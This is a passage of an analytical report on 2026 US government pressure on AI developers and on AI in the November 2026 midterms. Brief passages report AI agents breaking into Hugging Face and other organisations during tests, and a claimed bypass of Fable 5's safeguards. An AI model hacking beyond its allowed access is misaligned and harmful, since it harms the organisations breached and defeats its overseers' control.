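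The Pentagon completed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning its negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Two days earlier, Michael had written the memo in which he called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had designated it under two different laws. The California case concerned a 2010 law about the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that Anthropic didn't meet the law's definition, that the Pentagon had skipped required steps, and that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to make contractors boycott Anthropic.

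The Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude. Lin also rejected a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, the kind of claim that succeeded against President Truman in the steel seizure case. A future president who dropped a developer without first disparaging it would probably be in a stronger legal position.

The Washington case concerned a 2018 law that covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court there, upheld the designation two to one. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* explains that the majority took "manipulate" to include arranging, operating or controlling, so a supplier's motives don't matter. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions and had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other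 law, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports her view that a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law describes. Anthropic argues that the majority's reading could apply to any government contractor. That seems only slightly exaggerated, because most software comes with limits on its use.

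Together, the rulings let the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other agencies can still buy it, and contractors can use it in the rest of their business. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, which the government opposed on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

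### What the Pentagon said it feared

The government's explanation changed during the litigation. In a statement of 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. A week later, after Anthropic had given evidence that this was technically impossible, he wrote only about the risk that a future version could contain hidden changes. By May, the government's lawyer had told the appeals court that the main issue was trust and that Anthropic might add "new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

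The two sides also describe the negotiations differently. Michael says that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Amodei says that the limits concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. Both accounts could be true, because a ban on a broad area of use becomes an operational matter when a commander wants an exception during a battle.

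Outside supporters of the Pentagon make a more modest case than Hegseth did. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company can criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that a supplier creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential product. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it does little to justify telling every contractor to boycott the company.

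The prediction of new red lines has since gained some support. On 8 October Anthropic announced rules against using Claude to build targeting or fire control software, or to turn drones into weapons, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. These rules go further than the two limits in dispute in February, but Anthropic had already lost the Pentagon's business when it announced them. In November Michael still called the company a supply chain risk and complained that it barred battlefield management and weapons development (Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)).

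### Whether the ban made military AI less cautious

Anthropic kept its limits, so the pressure didn't make the company less cautious. The effect on the military's use of AI is harder to judge. The Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other models within weeks.

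OpenAI, one of the suppliers replacing Anthropic, says it has similar limits. It announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. In July it said that its contracts ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). If these terms are as firm as they sound, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI much of what it had refused to accept from Anthropic. Amodei didn't think they were, and reportedly told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". How firm they are depends on the exact contract wording, and the public has seen little of it. The Intercept had to sue for the military contract records described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle,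 2026).

Contract terms matter more because the models do little to prevent military use. The testing company Vals AI asked models to mark military targets in aerial images. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 92% of its responses to satellite images, compared with 6% for Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Anthropic called the results unacceptable and promised more safeguards. The results also weaken the Pentagon's claim that Anthropic would secretly train Claude to refuse military work, since its newer models were more likely to do this kind of task.

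The ban may make other suppliers less willing to voice doubts, since they have seen what happened to Anthropic. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared the same treatment, and 38 people who work in AI said that the measures discouraged experts from discussing the technology's dangers.

### Blocking access to Mythos and Fable

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block access to its Mythos and Fable models. It later lifted the order. Anthropic had given only selected companies and agencies access to its first Mythos model because the model was skilled at finding software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 was the public version of a later model, Mythos 5.

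According to The Cairo Review, Anthropic said the government believed it had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards but had given no evidence or details. The company thought the problem was limited and didn't justify a broad restriction. The press reported that Amazon's cloud business had alerted officials. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, so it stood to lose from a false alarm.

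The government's legal basis for delaying or restricting a model is unclear. The Cairo Review describes cloud providers, developers, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvising a decision, and says nobody had established who had the authority to make it. That uncertainty made it hard for Anthropic to know whether it could refuse, and it complied while disputing the reasons.

The block led to more caution, at least for a time. Without details of the flaw, it is impossible to judge whether the block prevented any harm. Anthropic has continued the Fable line, and Vals AI tested Fable 5.2 that autumn.

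In February the administration attacked Anthropic for restricting Claude, and in June it restricted Fable over Anthropic's objections. Both times officials wanted the final decision for themselves, and the greater caution in June was a side effect. The Cairo Review also points out that deciding case by case has a drawback, because customers who fear that Washington could suddenly cut off an American model have more reason to choose an open one they can run themselves, particularly a Chinese one.

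### GPT-5.6 and voluntary review

OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview, at the administration's request. The request had no legal force, so OpenAI could have refused, but Anthropic's experience in February gave it reason to fear the consequences. The preview added some caution because officials and outside testers could examine the model before most users had access.

OpenAI's agreement is weak evidence of government control, however, because the company may have been happy to give it. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote in July that OpenAI supports federal testing of advanced models. The company also had a commercial reason to cooperate, because the government had just become a more important customer.

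Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, created a regular process for the government to review AI models before release. The White House had withdrawn an earlier version of the order in late May, which The Cairo Review sees as a sign of disagreement within the administration. The order rules out licensing, and the 30-day review process is voluntary. Developers who take part give the government access to a model, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, tests it under classified conditions.

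The order goes further than Biden's reporting duty because the government does the testing itself, but it is weaker in that a developer can decline. If the process delays a release by the full 30 days, a company that skips it gains a month on competitors that take part, which can start a race to release first. AI executives reportedly believe that the government expects them to participate anyway. The order probably makes releases slightly more careful, because officials may find a danger that the developer missed, but it doesn't let them block the model.

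Having the NSA test models also creates a conflict of interest, even without state ownership. The agency was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, so its spying could benefit from the same ability that it might have to treat as a danger when testing a model for release.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, five weeks before the midterm elections, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House. Anthropic had lost in the appeals court four days earlier. The Associated Press reported that the accord's main measures were internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump said he would appoint someone to supervise the accord.

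The accord has no legal force, so each company could have refused to sign and can still withdraw, though Trump called it morally binding. Its effect on the companies' caution is unknown because they have until the end of 2026 to hire their auditors. That effect will depend largely on whether auditors can publish bad results and whether boards have to act on them. Auditors chosen and paid by the company may hesitate to report bad results, as happens in financial auditing.

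The accord is closer to industry self-regulation than to soft nationalisation. Officials get no seat on the boards and no vote on releases. But the government can later cite a company's public promise against it, and a developer that dismissed its auditor after signing would find it harder to resist a compulsory rule.

### Whether control requires ownership

| Measure | Legal basis | Could the company refuse? | Effect on caution |
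|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon ban on Claude | 2018 supply chain law, upheld so far | Yes, at the cost of military business | No clear change |
| Block on Mythos and Fable | Unclear | Unclear, and Anthropic complied | More, temporarily |
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | None, a request | Yes | More, temporarily |
| Review before release | Executive order | Yes | Slightly more |
| White House accord | None, a voluntary agreement | Yes | Not yet known |

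The US government restricted access to two companies' models in 2026 without owning a share in either, so this kind of control does not require ownership. A passive minority stake like the one in Intel would have added little to the government's control.

Making a company do something it opposes was much harder. The Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contracts, threatened its other business and called it a danger to the country, but the company kept both limits. An owner with a majority of the votes could have replaced the board and changed the terms. Ownership may matter most when a government wants to remove a developer's safeguards, which is a reason to be wary of state ownership.

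Anthropic could afford to refuse because most of its customers are private. It raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The Pentagon agreement had been worth at most 0.25% of that sum. A start-up that depended on military contracts would have had far less choice. The courts also mattered, because Lin suspended the contractor boycott 27 days after Hegseth announced it. If the boycott had lasted a year, Anthropic might have had to give in.

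Needing a model can also weaken the government's position. The Pentagon could replace Claude because other companies offered general-purpose models. Mythos was harder to replace. In April, while the government was defending the blacklisting in court, White House officials were holding talks with Anthropic about using Mythos, which the company called productive. The Cairo Review predicts that dependence will eventually have the opposite effect, and that the state will demand guaranteed access and the right to override a developer's limits once a model becomes essential to the military.

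The best test of that prediction would come if Hegseth carried out his threat to invoke the Defense Production Act. No court has decided whether the act can force a developer to supply a model without the limits the developer considers necessary.

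## The US midterm elections of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, five weeks after six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Midterm elections fall halfway through a president's term and fill every seat in the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. Candidates argued about AI throughout the campaign, and owners and executives of AI companies paid for some of the advertising, so this election is a good place to look for an opportunistic cycle.

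### How data centres brought AI into the campaign

Data centres are the visible part of the AI industry, and many voters blame them for higher electricity bills. According to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, Democrats united around the issue about a year before the vote. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, thought data centres also represented people's fear of losing their jobs to AI. In Ohio, Democrats attacked the Republican senator Jon Husted for supporting tax breaks for data centres. His own party's Senate campaign committee had called the issue an "anchor" around his neck, and he lost to Sherrod Brown.

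The summer's hacking incidents gave voters and politicians another reason to worry about AI. METR later described how AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) says such attacks drew Congress's attention to AI, but calls the chance of a safety law before November remote. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) also found lawmakers more willing to regulate but saw no quick route to a law.

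One obstacle was a dispute over preemption, or whether federal law should override state law. Technology companies wanted a single set of national rules, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these actions was a statute.

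The dispute crossed party lines. In June, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would stop states from adding duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, opposed the three-year limit because "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

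### What the polls measured

News organisations reported these answers from NBC's exit poll, a survey of people who had voted, and from two other national polls:

| Survey | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centres were a "crucial" factor in their vote for Congress | 23% |
| NBC exit poll | They were a "major" factor | 33% |
| NBC exit poll | Would oppose a new data centre in their community | 76% |
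| NBC exit poll | AI will harm society more than it will help | Two-thirds |
| CNN, September | Had fears or concerns about the growth of AI | More than 75% |
| Gallup | Opposed data centres in their community | Seven in ten |

The first two answers add up to the widely quoted 56%. Yet Nazzaro and Frazin report that voters were more concerned about the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy. In a Marquette poll of Wisconsin voters before the election, data centres ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

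These results are compatible because rating an issue is different from ranking it. A voter could tell NBC that AI was crucial and say the same about prices and the war with Iran, so many voters could call AI crucial even if it was nobody's main concern. NBC also asked about AI and data centres together, so the result counts both voters angry about a local data centre and voters worried about losing their jobs. The 23% who called the subject crucial are a better guide to how many votes it might have changed, although their answers do not show which party gained.

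Opposition to data centres did not always change votes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed having a data centre nearby but still voted for Republican candidates. Democrats also had other advantages, and Financial Express' *US Midterms 2026* (2026) emphasises living costs, tariffs and the Iran war, which had begun in February.

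Local ballot measures are more direct evidence of what voters wanted. By one count, voters in 10 states decided 41 measures on restricting data centres, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. But 21 of these votes were in Ohio, and some of the measures were only advisory. Towns are also more likely to hold these votes when a project has already angered residents, so the results may overstate opposition elsewhere.

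### The two funding networks

Most of the AI industry's election money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns but cannot give money directly to federal candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which started a few months later to oppose it, supports stronger safeguards. Each has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

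Anthropic and people at OpenAI funded opposing sides. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were among Leading the Future's biggest donors, and that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First. The network's non-profit arm raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. That condition may have had a limited effect, because a gift for a group's other work can free up money for campaigns.

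| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Reported spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Winners in early reports | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

NDTV Profit (2026) gives these totals, though the Public First total is the group's own figure. They add up to $117 million, but a tracker run by the writer Molly White counted only $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. Spending on state races and gifts to other committees may explain part of the gap. For example, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, a California state senator running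 for Congress.

Even the larger total is small compared with other spending in 2026. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent $166 million, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million.

### The Bores primary

The networks' most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for a seat in Manhattan. One candidate was Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge, using official filings, puts the combined figure at $21.3 million, or 42% of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on all the primaries.

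Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, who led by 39.1% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted, according to HR NEWS (2026). Leading the Future had helped to defeat its first major target, although the AI network that backed Bores spent more on the race. The result does not show that voters rejected AI regulation, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and had the support of the governor, the retiring congressman and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. A Bloomberg-backed super PAC spent $10 million on him.

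Many observers thought the attacks had helped Bores by letting him run as an opponent of the AI industry. NDTV Profit reports that after the primary, Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million under pressure from OpenAI's employees. Both networks then largely stayed out of the general election, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

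### Why 41 of 48 is not a better record than 10 of 17

In the early count, Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races and Public First's won 59%, but Leading the Future had backed many candidates who were almost certain to win. If a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and 8 who each have a 25% chance, it can expect about 41 of the 48 to win even if its money changes nothing.

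The early count was also incomplete because two of Leading the Future's races remained undecided, including Cindy Hyde-Smith's Senate race in Mississippi. Democrats held 54 Senate seats with only Mississippi and Alaska uncalled, according to The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026). They ended with 56, so they must have won both seats, and Hyde-Smith must have lost. The network therefore had at most 42 winners.

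Measuring the donors' success by dollars instead of candidates can give a very different result. White's *Election results* tracks cryptocurrency and AI money together. In the primaries for 88 seats, the donors got the result they wanted in 80, or 91%, but only 72% of their money went to the winning side. White also separates close races from those where a group backed the favourite, which is a much better way to judge whether the money mattered.

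Leading the Future did badly in the close races it entered. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". An attack advertisement also used the industry's donations against Graham, according to Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms* (2026). The money may have hurt her, although Republicans who received no such support also lost in states they had expected to hold.

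Party explains much of the variation in win rates across all groups. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) found that the Republican group SLF PAC put only 3% of its $345.1 million in decided races behind winners, while all $281.5 million from the Democratic group WinSenate went to the winning side. This gap reflects a very good year for Democrats more than WinSenate's skill at choosing candidates. Public First's losses also included several Republicans.

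A win also does not always give a donor the policy it wants. Donalds came out in favour of state AI regulation after Leading the Future had paid for his advertisements. Public First did help elect two architects of state AI laws, Wiener and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. But Off the Kuff's *The AI candidates for Congress* notes that a super PAC connected to Anthropic also advertised a Texas Republican, Carlos De La Cruz, as Trump-endorsed and strong on border security. He lost, and a victory would have revealed little about voters' views on AI. Donors who spend on safe seats may instead be seeking access to lawmakers, who can block a bill much more easily than pass one.

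### Whether Trump timed AI policy to the vote

The dates of the main federal measures give some idea of whether the election influenced them.

| Date | Measure or event | Time from the vote | Most likely reason for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | Order against state AI laws | 47 weeks before | Industry pressure and competition with China |
| 20 March 2026 | White House plan for a national standard | 33 weeks before | The same |
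| 2 June | Order on voluntary model review | 22 weeks before | Fear of AI-assisted hacking |
| June | Block on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable | About 20 weeks before | A reported flaw in safeguards |
| 23 June | Bores primary | 19 weeks before | Election calendar |
| 1 July | Trade commission vote on state laws | 18 weeks before | The December order |
| July | AI hacking incidents | About 16 weeks before | – |
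| 29 September | White House accord | 5 weeks before | Incidents, and possibly the election |
| Mid-November | New limits on remote access to chips | 2 weeks after | Nvidia scandal and fear of China |

The June order came before the July incidents, but officials already knew of Mythos's hacking ability. Some of Trump's allies were also pressing him to act. In May, 62 conservative leaders asked the White House for compulsory testing and government approval of frontier models, according to Tech Policy Press' *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), but Trump chose a voluntary process. By the time IAPP wrote about it, the White House had shared an outline with a few companies but not with the public, although a president looking for votes would have had good reason to publicise it.

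The block on Anthropic's models fits electoral timing even less well. The administration lifted it around the start of July, four months before the election, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The September accord is the best candidate for an opportunistic measure. Trump could present it to voters before the election, while the companies' main obligation fell due afterward. Truthout's *The Tech Oligarchs Have Captured Washington*, written from the left, dismisses the accord as a handshake deal. But the accord followed a summer of security failures, which gave the companies and the government a reason to show they were responding. Without a document or statement linking the date to the election, those failures are at least as good an explanation for the timing.

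Trump kept supporting data centre construction despite public opposition, even though this was the issue where a change in policy would have pleased most voters. In his second term, he had little to gain personally from a popular change, although his party stood to benefit.

Texas offers better evidence of electoral timing. Governor Greg Abbott, who had wanted Texas to be the "epicenter of AI development", announced during his re-election campaign that the state would stop issuing permits for new data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some, and officials then shut down the automatic system that issued them. Abbott's opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the pause one "in name only" and beat him. This may be an example of an opportunistic cycle that voters recognised, but Abbott could also have been worried about the power supply, and a single case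 cannot establish a pattern.

The chip rule that followed the Nvidia scandal came too late to win votes. If Trump had issued it in October, it might have helped Republican candidates who wanted to look tough on China.

### What had changed by early December

Republicans went into the election with majorities of 218–212 in the House and 53–47 in the Senate. By 1 December, Democrats had won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a 56–44 majority in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new Congress convenes in January 2027.

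With control of Congress, Democrats can hold hearings and demand documents, but they cannot pass AI laws alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which means about 30 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Sanders's plan for public ownership of AI companies would need the same majorities and would probably lose some Democratic votes.

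The clearest early effect of the election was on the FRONTIER Act. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would override state rules only where they were weaker than the federal ones. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to build new ones. Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. This looks like the start of a partisan cycle, because a Democrat dropped a concession once her party had won the majority. But the bill would still need Republican support to become law.

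Democrats also promised to investigate the government's chip exports, AI companies' reporting of safety incidents and federal surveillance. Nvidia's Jensen Huang was due to appear before House and Senate committees in early December, including the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Senior Democrats wanted to know why Trump had pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang. Some incoming committee leaders already opposed a special House panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees. Members of both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which can draft laws but not pass them.

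In the outgoing Congress, the Senate voted 73–25 on 9 November to advance a bill that would protect other electricity customers from costs that data centres create, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Senators had introduced the bill in September, so the election did not prompt it, though it may have increased support. On 23 November the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a data centre company accused of helping restricted Nvidia chips reach China, along with six other companies. Leaders of both parties in the House supported adding tighter chip controls to the annual defence bill. The Nvidia scandal explains this support better than the election does, since many of the supporters belonged to the party that had just lost its majority.

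Congress had still not passed a general AI safety law. States may act sooner, because Democrats gained six governorships, bringing their total to 30. Candidates who took a hard line on data centres won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026). Hinojosa has promised to halt data centre construction in Texas, where developers plan to build about a quarter of the US capacity due by 2030. If she succeeds, companies may build in other states, but moving projects of that size would take time.
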